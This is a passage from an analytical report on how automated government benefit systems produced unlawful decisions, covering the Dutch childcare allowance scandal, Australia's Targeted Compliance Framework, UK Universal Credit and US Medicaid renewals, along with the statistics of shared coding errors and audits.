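| 24 April 2019 | A parent was €115.44 short on a bill of €11,891 | The gap was too small to justify an allowance of zero |
| 23 October 2019 | Parents could prove only part of their costs | The office could grant an allowance for the part paid |

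Dutch law has a general protection against excessively harsh decisions. Article 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act requires an authority to weigh the interests at stake, except where a statute limits this, and forbids consequences that are out of proportion to the decision's purpose. In 2016 the court held that the childcare law and the Awir left nothing to weigh, so the proportionality test did not apply. Zijlstra stresses that the court did not review proportionality at all, even lightly.

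The rulings then gave officials a reason not to change course. The benefits office had argued in court for a reading of the law that was optional, but after the rulings officials thought it was compulsory. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for the tax authority, wanted parents who used a childcare organisation called De Appelbloesem to pay only their missing contributions. After the ruling of 19 December, his officials advised him that the law required full recovery, and he accepted this. In late 2014 the tax authority itself proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contributions, but officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs did not want a change.

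Legal scholars did little to challenge this. Zijlstra found only two authors who criticised the case law before October 2019. One was Scheltema. The other, H.A. Elbert, a tax adviser and former inspector, pointed out in 2018 how abruptly the rule took effect. A parent with an €18,000 allowance could keep it if the bill was €18,001, but had to repay all of it if the bill was €17,999.

### What changed in October 2019

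The court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two rulings on 23 October 2019, although the articles it interpreted had not changed. Article 1.7 still tied the allowance to the costs of childcare, but the court now accepted that these could be the costs a parent had paid, even if they fell short of the agreed total. This gave the benefits office a choice about the amount, and article 3:4 then required it to weigh the parent's interests. The court also held that article 26, which it had previously read as a strict duty to recover, allowed the office to adapt a recovery to individual circumstances.

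The benefits office had argued that partial allowances would encourage cheating, because parents who stood to lose only the excess if caught might overstate their costs and hope to avoid a check. This argument has some force. The court accepted that preventing cheating mattered, but not that it justified taking the whole allowance from someone who had paid part of the bill. The rule was also a poor deterrent because it penalized a parent who had lost a receipt as heavily as one who had invented the hours. A fine for deliberate overstatement would deter cheating without ruining parents who had made careless mistakes.

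On 9 October, shortly before the court's ruling, two state secretaries decided to develop a system of proportional allowances. The cabinet introduced it by decree in December, and a wider hardship clause followed in 2020.

Lawyers disagree about how much freedom the benefits office had until then to be lenient. M.E. Gonzalez Perez argues that the court had already given some weight to individual circumstances in rulings since 2013, and that the office itself refused to be flexible. The court had made exceptions, for example where the office had unlawfully stopped an allowance in the middle of a year. Zijlstra replies that these exceptions do not outweigh the court's strict position on partial payment, and the 2016 ruling supports him. He also thinks it unlikely, though possible, that the court would have changed its position earlier if the office had argued for a more lenient reading.

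It is therefore hard to say whether the office's enforcement of this rule departed from the law before October 2019. On one view, the later rulings clarified what the Childcare Act had always meant, so the office had applied the wrong rule since 2009. On another, the law at any time is what the highest court says it is, so the office was applying it correctly. The 2020 inquiry leaned towards the first view, saying that the administrative courts had helped to enforce the legislation more ruthlessly than it required.

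People who check enforcement software would have found Robodebt's error if they had compared the software with the law, but a lawyer who compared the Dutch office's rule with the case law of 2016 would have approved it. The rule would also have passed tests based on court rulings. Only someone willing to question the rulings themselves, or to ask whether the outcome made sense, would have objected.

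### What the risk model did

In 2013 the Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The benefits office responded by checking more applications before it paid, with the help of a computer system introduced in 2011. A risk classification model flagged suspect applications. The model used several dozen indicators and was self-learning, meaning that it derived its signs of risk from past examples of correct and incorrect applications instead of following a list written by officials.

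One of the indicators was Dutch citizenship, for which the model used the applicant's nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this processing was improper and discriminatory, and that it lasted at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The office may have used the model for longer than that. The Venice Commission treats the model as part of the system introduced by 2011, and writes that the system selected applicants of foreign origin for detailed scrutiny. That wording may overstate nationality's role, since it was one of dozens of indicators and neither report says how much weight it carried.

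A high score led to a manual check, in which an official could ask the applicant for more documents. The model did not determine whether a parent was entitled to the allowance, calculate a debt or determine how to collect it. Nationality was a poor basis even for choosing which files to check, because it is no evidence of whether a parent has paid a childminder. An unnecessary check could also do serious harm, because one missing document could cost a family a year's allowance.

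The training examples may have caused a further problem. A file counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake, even an innocent one. If many of the mistakes were innocent, the model would have learned to pick out people who struggle with forms, and officials could have mistaken them for likely fraudsters. The inquiry did not examine this risk, so it remains plausible but unproven.

### CAF 11

Other families came under suspicion without any score. In summer 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue people who organised large-scale fraud. Its investigation of one childminding agency became known as CAF 11. Because the team suspected the agency, the benefits office stopped the allowances of the agency's clients as a group, without first assessing each family.

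The investigators eventually concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the office kept treating the parents as suspects. Its staff thought the parents had probably not acted in good faith, and a single missing document was enough for them to demand repayment of several years of allowances. The tax authority's leaders knew this could affect innocent people. In 2015 they noted the "dilemma" of an approach that assumed 80% of a group were in the wrong and 20% in the right, and decided to raise it with politicians, but the item later disappeared from their action list. The 2020 inquiry found no data behind the 80% figure.

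The National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 of these families in August 2017, after the Council of State had found that the office had stopped the payments unlawfully. Sandra Palmen, the office's legal adviser, had recommended compensation in an internal memo that March, but managers did not follow her advice. Most of the CAF 11 parents waited until December 2019 for compensation. The government had long thought the case was isolated, but in 2019 it emerged that officials had used similar methods in other CAF investigations.

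The office also had a financial reason to be strict. Under a plan from 2013, it received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back each year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second, broader inquiry, argues that business cases of this kind encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none.

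### The label of intent or gross negligence

A parent who could not repay at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority set the monthly amount according to what the parent could afford. After two years the instalments ended, but the authority could keep deducting the debt from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. It refused a plan if it thought the debt had probably arisen through intent or gross negligence.

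A parent with this label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the €10,000 debt in Scheltema's example, that would be about €417 a month for someone whose income was low enough to qualify for a large allowance. Parents who fell behind could lose their cars or even their homes. Collection from them generally had no end date, and debt counsellors could turn them away because of the label.

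The evidence is incomplete on whether any debt above a fixed amount triggered the label automatically, as is often claimed. A memo from February 2016 proposed applying the label by default, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance. The aim was to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The 2020 inquiry could not establish whether officials carried out the proposal. A memo from November 2019 confirms that the authority used a financial threshold in such decisions, but the inquiry's account does not give the amount or explain whether crossing it was enough. The size of a debt clearly played some part, but a large debt is not evidence of bad intent, because a parent could lose the whole allowance over a small mistake.

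The authority gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later reviewed a random sample and found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases. These included cases with no clear evidence of intent or gross negligence, but also cases in which officials had not properly recorded a reason or had never told the parent the grounds, so some of these parents may have done something wrong. The figure still shows that officials imposed a severe penalty with very little care.

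### Was the algorithm to blame?

Amnesty International emphasises the discriminatory algorithm. The first of two parliamentary inquiries found that the legislature, the administration and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The second concluded in 2024 that all three had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens in a climate of hostility to fraud. The Venice Commission also looked for failings in all three, but declined to draw causal links between particular failings and particular harms.

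The inquiries do not refute Amnesty's account. Parliament had excluded risk profiles based on nationality from the first inquiry's remit, so that report's brief treatment of the model does not show that the model was unimportant. The second inquiry examined risk-based checks and found that they made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, which violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

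Without the model, the office would still have demanded full repayment from parents with small gaps in their records, as it already did before the new computer system existed. The CAF 11 families would still have lost their allowances, because officials targeted them through their childminding agency. If the office had used the same model and recovered money proportionally, many people would still have gone through unfair and worrying checks, but a missing €300 would have cost them about €265.

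Invented figures show how the causes combined. Suppose a Dutch parent has a 5% chance of a check, an otherwise identical foreign parent has a 20% chance, and half of all checks turn up some small gap in the paperwork. If a gap costs €10,000, the average loss is €250 for the Dutch parent and €1,000 for the foreign parent. If proportional recovery reduces that cost to €265, the averages fall to about €7 and €27. A better reading of the law would therefore have made the losses bearable but not cured the discrimination, because the foreign parent would still lose four times as much on average.

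The debts were so large mainly because of the all-or-nothing reading of the law, for which the benefits office and the Council of State share responsibility. Lawmakers contributed by leaving out a hardship clause and failing to step in later. The model caused parents to be checked unequally, which was wrong in itself even when a check found nothing, though people chose to include nationality as an input. Officials' own conduct explains the sudden loss of payments in CAF 11 and most of the hardship caused by collection. The all-or-nothing reading determined what parents owed, but it did not require officials to refuse affordable payment plans.

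The courts had not approved everything that officials did. Stopping allowances for whole groups of parents broke the law on suspending allowances, and the use of nationality broke data protection law. These parts are closer to Robodebt, because a competent lawyer could have identified them as unlawful at the time. But reviewing only the model would have missed the rule that produced the largest debts.

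### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed nearly 70,000 parents and recognised 43,753 people as victims, according to the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026), a set of government answers to parliament's finance committee. Each victim receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including just over €1.7 billion for this basic compensation.

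The recovery operation has repeated some of the failings it was meant to repair. After failing a quick first test, 14,805 parents were later recognised as victims in the full assessment. Courts had ordered the recovery office 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five. At the end of 2025 it still had 8,703 objections to deal with.

Many parents also claim for further losses, such as a home or a business. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 in total, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027, but that looks doubtful because most parents use SGH, a foundation that was completing only about 300 claims a month in September. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel,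 Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH needs to complete at least 675 a month. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the ignored memo of 2017, is now the state secretary responsible for speeding this up.

There is also a dispute about whether the government has compensated too many people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received victim status. That would be almost half of all recognised victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the wrongly granted status.

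Palmen rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. Part of the disagreement concerns parents whose allowance the office set at zero because they supposedly never answered its letters. Postal records can show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded. Palmen argues that only a complete reassessment could establish who was a victim, and she refuses to put parents through one or to ask for money back. This is humane, but it leaves the true number of victims unknown. The government accepted 43,753 people as victims, but on several different grounds, so that figure cannot show how many of them the all-or-nothing reading harmed.

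The state may also owe money to people who never applied for the allowance. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the court found the state could have foreseen the harm that years of recovering the allowance would do to them. Members of parliament questioned the government about the judgment on 3 December.

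## What happens when the law and the software fall out of step over time?

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss appointments and other compulsory tasks, is a well-documented case of software that kept applying an old version of the law. In April 2022 Parliament let officials decide whether to impose the framework's harshest penalty, but the software went on imposing it automatically for more than two years.

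### From "must" to "may"

Australians on unemployment benefits have "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the IT system. Contracted employment providers record most failures to meet these obligations, and Services Australia (formerly the Department of Human Services) decides on financial penalties.

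A person who collects five demerits within six months enters the "Penalty Zone", unless an assessment finds them unable to meet their requirements. The next failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, and the one after that costs two weeks' payment. After a third, their payment is cancelled and they must wait four weeks and claim again. At the main benefit rates in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a person loses roughly $1,430 to $1,670 over those four weeks.

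Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 originally gave officials no choice about this. If a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse, "the Secretary must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" the penalty. The Secretary is the head of DEWR, but Services Australia's staff exercise the power. The instrument is a set of more detailed rules. From 8 April 2022 the section read "the Secretary may determine", which gave officials a choice. Parliament also dropped the reference to the instrument, but that change was less important.

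Under the new wording, an official who finds persistent failures and no reasonable excuse now also has to ask whether cancellation is appropriate in the person's circumstances. In its explanatory memorandum, the government said officials could decide not to cancel if the penalty "will have no practical effect or is otherwise not the appropriate response". It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

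| | Before 8 April 2022 | From 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Official finds no reasonable excuse | Law requires the penalty | Law requires a further decision on whether to impose it |
| Official records the failure | Software cancels the payment | Software cancels the payment |

Under the old law, the software encoded this step reasonably well. Once an official had rejected the excuse, only one result was possible, so the computer needed no further input. After the amendment, recording a failure settled only whether the person had an excuse, but the system also treated it as a decision to cancel. Officials did not consider whether to cancel either, since their procedures had not changed.

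Section 6A of the same Act lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own, so automation was not unlawful in itself. But a discretionary power requires a decision about whether to use it, and neither the officials nor the software made one. The Ombudsman therefore concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported 985 payment cancellations affecting 964 people in its second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with about 16% of the people using the same employment services. Nearly a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, that an official exercising discretion might well have taken into account.

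### Why nobody changed the system

DEWR had prepared the amendment itself but did not intend it to change anything in practice. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the new wording was meant to better reflect existing procedures. One aim was to support the practice of quickly restoring a payment when an excuse came to light after the cancellation. But Parliament enacted a much broader discretion, and officials had to apply the law as written, whatever the department had intended.

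DEWR's policy staff thought the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought policy staff understood what the amendment's new wording implied. The lawyers later said the wording was never designed to support automated decisions. Together the two teams knew enough to notice the conflict, but DEWR did not consider how the amendment would legally affect automated cancellations.

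When Services Australia saw the draft bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet about this and its other questions. After a meeting on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to Parliament a month after the meeting. The agency could not later produce any record of why it had been satisfied.

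Outside lawyers first noticed the conflict in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it publicly, and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until November.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused at the first warning, but thought the draft advice gave the department enough reason to act. There is a good case for an earlier pause, because stopping the penalties unnecessarily would have cost the government little, whereas each wrong cancellation took a month's income from someone living below the poverty line. The system made an average of about 37 of these cancellations a month, so if they were spread evenly, about 350 happened after the first warning.

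### The Deloitte review

In December 2024 DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the whole system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes more than 370 business rules that the department had not consistently linked to any law or policy. Rules for judging people's conduct were mixed with rules that kept the software running. The system had no reliable version control, a record of every change to the code. Staff had to work backwards from the software and its records to find out why the system had penalised someone.

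Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) also found no evidence that the system had ever included a function for exercising discretion. The firm could not give any assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

Deloitte also examined three earlier incidents, affecting 1,326 people, that DEWR had called "IT defects". It attributed two of them to flawed encodings rather than bugs. The third arose when technicians fixed errors that had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long and, in doing so, introduced another, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

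The firm partly blamed years of hard-coding, in which programmers write an exception directly into the program instead of changing a central rule. As a result, the system had accumulated thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code. An amendment to one section of an Act could require code changes in several places, and nobody had a complete list of them.

Despite these findings, Deloitte argued against suspending the whole framework, partly because it calculated a detected error rate of less than 0.01%. That figure is misleading. The 1,326 people are about 0.2% of the 640,000 in the system in an average month, so the lower figure seems to depend on counting the same people again every month. The 1,326 also exclude the 964 people whose payments the system cancelled without any exercise of discretion. Among cancellations under section 42AF(2), the error rate was 100%. Known errors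 are also weak evidence of the true error rate, because two errors in this system stayed hidden for more than five years.

Deloitte's work had its own errors. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the firm would refund part of its fee over alleged AI-generated mistakes, including references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version of September 2025 also amended a faulty summary of Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt. DEWR published further corrections in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

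These mistakes give reason to distrust the review's account of the literature and case law. Its findings about the IT system are more credible because they are based on departmental documents, interviews and analysis of the code. DEWR also admitted to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had not sufficiently translated the legislation into decision-making and the IT system, either in 2018 or after the 2022 changes.

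### Compensation and the restart

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations but chose to compensate only those people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted to dispute a refusal or claim for further losses had to find evidence from up to three years earlier, and the department's first letter did not include the cancellation date.

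Discretionary decisions are harder to correct than calculations. An agency that used the wrong tax rate can redo the calculation with the right one. But if no official exercised the discretion, a reviewer has to guess what one would have decided based on facts that nobody collected. Since the agencies caused this uncertainty, repaying everyone the four weeks' benefit would have been fairer than making individuals prove that a proper decision would have favoured them.

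A separate timing error may have affected far more people. Under section 42AM, someone whose payment is suspended has four weeks to "reconnect" with employment services before the payment can be cancelled, counted from when they are told how to do so. The software counted from when it notified them of the original failure, which gave them two days less. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites an analysis in The Guardian which found that more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, but the pause did not fully take effect, and the system cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December.

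DEWR confirms on its website that cancellations for missing the reconnection deadline and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026. The department's Secretary, Duggan, said in an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, that the remaining penalties, including those under section 42AF(2), should resume in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised to involve people in key decisions and to apply discretion where the law requires it.

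Since October, DEWR has also been inviting people to claim compensation for other cancellations. The offer covers the reconnection error from December 2020, and penalties imposed from April 2022 for refusing or leaving work where officials may not have used their discretion properly. Under DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, and claims for up to $250 in other financial losses need little evidence. Larger claims need more evidence, and an invitation does not guarantee payment. These terms are easier on claimants than the earlier process, but people must still make the case for compensation themselves.

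After the Deloitte review, ACOSS, a national advocate for people on low incomes, called for an immediate end to the framework. It pointed out that although most cancellations had stopped, hundreds of thousands of people were still having payments suspended each quarter. The Australian Greens' *Employment services "punishment without trial" is back* (2026) accuses DEWR of announcing the restart quietly.

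Another objection is that the required safeguards were missing. The 2022 Act that introduced the discretion also required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR delayed the framework after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would match the government's wider response on automated decisions. The department consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the replies when cancellations resumed.

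In DEWR's defence, it has a legal duty to run the framework, and testers can easily check whether software counts 28 days from the right date. But the duty to create the safeguards was just as binding and had been in force for more than four years.

### When Parliament changes the law to fit the practice

A government can also close a gap between law and practice by changing the law afterwards. Australia did this for income apportionment, a method of spreading the pay on a payslip evenly over the days it covers. Until December 2020, the law required officials to assess wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person earned them. Employers' pay periods often straddled two of these fortnights, so officials used apportionment to split the pay between them.

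This practice was less crude than Robodebt's averaging of annual pay because it used real payslips for short periods. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2023 that it had been unlawful and dated back to at least 2003.

The simplified benefit from the Robodebt examples shows the effect. It pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. Suppose a payslip covers 14 days, the first seven in one benefit fortnight and the rest in the next. The recipient did all the work in the first seven days and had no other earnings in either fortnight.

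| Pay for the 14 days | Correct benefit over both fortnights | Benefit after apportionment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $225 + $500 = $725 | $400 + $400 = $800 | $75 too much |
| $1,500 | $0 + $500 = $500 | $200 + $200 = $400 | $100 too little |

If Centrelink had paid the second person correctly and an official later checked the file by apportionment, the check would produce a false debt of $100.

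From 7 December 2020, a new law assessed wages when employers paid them, so there was no longer any need to work out when people had earned them. Old debts remained a problem until late 2025, when Parliament retrospectively validated the earlier use of apportionment through the Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025. In return, the government offered payments of up to $600 to people who had incurred affected debts.

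The main argument for validation is practical. Payslips often do not show which days a person worked, and many records from the early 2000s no longer exist. Recalculating every debt could cost more than the errors were worth, and some people would turn out to owe more. Apportionment is also a reasonable guess when nothing better is available, and it overstates some debts and understates others.

But validation makes an unlawful debt lawful without anyone checking whether the person owed the money. It also treats the government more leniently than the recipients, who could not have had their own mistakes legalised afterwards. Agencies may learn from it that an unlawful practice becomes safe once it is old and widespread enough. The argument from missing records is weakest for people who still have rosters showing when they worked, because officials could recalculate their debts properly.

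### Two salaries in one month

In the British case *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in June 2020, the software followed the regulations but produced arbitrary results. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, is assessed in fixed monthly periods that depend on the date of the claim. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers were paid near the end of their assessment periods. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the employer paid early, so they could receive two salaries in one period and none in the next.

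This cost them money because they could earn a certain amount each month before their benefit fell. Suppose that allowance is £300, and each pound earned above it reduces the benefit by 63p, the rate at the time. Someone who earns £1,000 a month normally loses £441 of benefit a month, or £882 over two months. If both salaries are paid in the first month, the reduction is 63% of £1,700, or £1,071. The second month's allowance goes unused, leaving the person £189 worse off on the same earnings.

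The government argued that an exception would require costly changes to a system designed to run automatically on payroll data, and that other groups might then ask for exceptions. The court agreed that the software applied the regulations correctly, but held that the government had acted irrationally by refusing to deal with such a specific and predictable problem. In November 2020 ministers changed the regulations so that officials could move one of the salaries to another period.

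The cost of changing software remains a legitimate consideration, and the judges stressed that the facts were unusual. But the ruling suggests that governments cannot always use that cost to defend an arbitrary rule. It also shows that comparing code with legislation is not enough, because a court may find fault with the legislation itself.

### What version control of law would require

Programmers can usually look up who changed a line of code and when. An agency that automates legal decisions needs a similar record of changes to the law, linked to its code history. Deloitte recommended a register that would trace each business rule to its basis in legislation and policy. The Australian and British cases suggest what it should contain.

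Each rule in the register should record its section of the Act, the dates on which that wording was in force, and any assumption the rule depends on. If the entry for the automatic cancellation had cited only section 42AF(2), a lawyer would have known where to look, but a note that the rule depended on cancellation being mandatory would have made the conflict with "may" obvious. A register would also expose practices such as income apportionment if lawyers had to confirm that the cited provision authorised the rule.

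An amendment to any listed provision, or a court ruling that reinterprets one, should trigger a review of every rule linked to it. A simple alert would probably not have helped DEWR, whose staff knew about the new wording and thought it changed nothing. A stronger trigger would switch off an automatic penalty on the day the amendment took effect, unless a lawyer had confirmed in writing that the rule was still lawful. Software that pays benefits would need to keep running by default, since stopping it would hurt the people it serves.

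When an agency suspends a rule, its software also has to stop applying it. After DEWR paused cancellations, 45 still went through because nothing reliably blocked them. Deloitte therefore urged the department to stop its system from sending paused cancellations to Services Australia, and to keep copies of working versions of the software so that it could restore one after a faulty update.

Finally, each decision should carry a permanent record of the facts used, the version of the code and the version of the law. With those records, DEWR could have searched for every penalty after 8 April 2022 that relied on the old wording, and found all 985 cancellations almost at once. The agency could rerun those cases automatically where the law requires only a calculation, and where it requires discretion, officials could use the search results to contact the people affected while their evidence was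 still fresh.

The register would need two sets of dates, because Parliament can change the law for past periods. An official who reviewed a 2018 debt in 2024 had to treat income apportionment as unlawful, but one who reviews the same debt today has to treat it as valid. To explain both decisions, the agency must record which law applied to 2018 and when Parliament changed it.

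## How does one coding error become thousands of wrong decisions?

An official who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong. If the same misreading gets into software, it affects every case with the relevant feature, in every office that uses the program. This is a shared error, meaning a mistake in a common rule or data source that makes every case of a certain kind wrong in the same way. The Australian software that kept cancelling payments after "must" became "may" in the law had this kind of error.

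### Independent mistakes and shared errors

Suppose 1,000 officials decide 100 cases each, and one case in ten involves a second job. Each official has a 5% chance of misreading the rule on second jobs. About 50 will misread it and get ten cases wrong each, for a total of about 500 wrong decisions out of 100,000. The total will almost always be between 300 and 700.

If one program instead decides all 100,000 cases, and its designers have the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 95% chance that nobody receives a wrong decision and a 5% chance that all 10,000 people with second jobs do. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 500, so automation has not made the average outcome worse, but it has replaced regular, scattered mistakes with a small chance of a disaster. Designers can also study one rule far more carefully than a busy official can, which is a real argument for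 automation if they do.

Once the mistake is in the program, the expected number of wrong decisions is the number of cases multiplied by the share that have the feature the program mishandles. If that share is 10%, 100,000 cases would produce 10,000 wrong decisions, and a million cases would produce 100,000.

Handling more cases does not average out such a coding error, as it can with random mistakes. If careless officials overcharge or undercharge everyone by $100 with equal probability, the average error over 10,000 cases will typically be about $1, because most of the mistakes cancel. A program that overcharges one person in ten by $100 has an average error of $10 however many cases it handles. The cancelling mainly benefits the treasury, since each person an official overcharged has still lost $100.

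Rechecking also catches officials' mistakes better than a program's. If another official with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule rechecks the 500 wrong decisions, only about 25 should remain wrong, while running the program again would correct none of its 10,000. And when officials disagree, people with identical circumstances get different answers, which gives somebody a reason to ask why. A program with a shared error gives those people the same answer, so there is no discrepancy to question.

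People can share errors too if they work from the same manual, as the officers who handled Deanna Amato's debt did.

### Robodebt's increase in volume

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared tax records with reported income for years before Robodebt, but its officers manually reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. In a November 2016 press release quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, said a new online system was starting 20,000 interventions a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) also reports about 20,000 letters a week, and says the department expected to carry out around 783,000 assessments in the 2016–17 financial year, about 39 times the earlier annual number.

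The department could not have done this with the old checks in place. Previously, an officer investigated a discrepancy and asked the employer to verify the person's income, according to BusinessDesk's *Robo debt disaster serves as a warning on automation projects*. Officers had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it gave a realistic figure. The new system applied it automatically when the recipient supplied no acceptable alternative. According to a passage from the Royal Commission's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side, and this was critical to achieving the predicted savings.

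The telephone call to an employer could show that an averaged figure was wrong, and it also limited how many debts the department could raise in a week. Removing the call therefore led to more errors and made each one less likely to be caught.

### Why most of the accused may have complied

Checking everyone instead of only the most suspicious cases also raises the share of accused people who are innocent. Suppose a program checks the records of 100,000 people, 2% of whom committed a violation. It catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the people who complied. It therefore accuses 1,900 of the 2,000 violators and 4,900 of the 98,000 others, so 72% of the 6,800 people accused did nothing wrong.

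The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common violations are among the records checked. In the table, the program stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Records with a real violation | True findings | False positives | Share of the accused who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 72% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 17% |

An agency that checks only its most suspicious files is nearer the bottom row. If it then runs the same test on everybody, it moves towards the top row and starts accusing mostly innocent people, using a method that seemed reliable in the old program. These rates are invented, and Robodebt's may have been quite different, but Robodebt made the same move from selected files to mass checking.

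The usual remedy is a second test. If officials check all 6,800 findings, are right 95% of the time, and make mistakes unrelated to the program's, they will uphold about 1,805 true findings and 245 false ones, so the share of innocent people among those still flagged falls to 12%. But if the 4,900 false positives all come from one misread rule and the officials misread it the same way, they will uphold all 4,900.

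### What an audit can miss

Agencies often have auditors check a random sample of decisions. Suppose a fault affects 1% of cases and an auditor examines 300. The chance that the sample contains no faulty case is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is good by ordinary standards. But if the fault affects one case in a thousand, a sample of 300 would miss it 74% of the time, and the auditor would need to examine about 3,000 cases to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

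An auditor can find examples of an error without recognising that they share a cause. If a fault affects 1% of cases, a sample of 300 will contain three of them on average, and the auditor might put those down to ordinary carelessness. In a system with a million cases, the same fault would affect 10,000 people. The auditor needs to ask what caused each mistake, and then search all the records for the same cause.

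These calculations also assume that the auditor knows the right answer. An auditor who judges each decision by the faulty manual will find no errors, whether they check 300 cases or the full million. The quality check on Amato's debt failed in this way and left the averaging in place.

### Medicaid renewals by household

Medicaid is the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal rules. Those rules require states to try to renew each person's coverage separately, using data they already hold, before asking the person for anything.

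In 2023, federal officials found that 30 states had been testing whole households, rather than each person, for automatic Medicaid renewal. *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, explains how people lost coverage as a result. If a state could not automatically renew everyone in a family, it sent renewal forms to all of them. If the forms did not come back, it ended everyone's coverage, even when its own data showed that some of them still qualified.

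Children suffered most because their income limits are generally higher than adults'. For example, a state might cover parents in families earning up to $30,000 and children in families earning up to $50,000. In a family earning $40,000, the state should renew the child automatically and ask only about the parent. But under the household test, the child's insurance depended on whether the parent returned a form.

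Roughly 500,000 people wrongly lost coverage. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the fault had affected more than 100,000 people, Becker's reported in *HHS*. States had removed at least 7.1 million people from Medicaid for all reasons by 20 September 2023, according to Healthcare Finance News, so the wrongful removals equaled about 7% of that total.

Thirty state systems had the same fault, so dividing the work among separate organisations does not guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. It helped that one federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), could put the same question to every state. CMS wrote to them on 30 August and announced the reinstatements three weeks later in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

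### Motorway cameras out of step with their signs

Some English motorways have variable speed limits, which operators change according to traffic and display on electronic signs. The cameras have to compare each car's speed with the limit on display at that moment. After an upgrade that began in 2019, there was sometimes a slight delay between the signs and the cameras. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives the example of a sign that changes from 40 to 50 miles per hour. A driver who speeds up to 50 is obeying the sign, but a camera still using the old limit records an offence, even if it measures the car's speed correctly.

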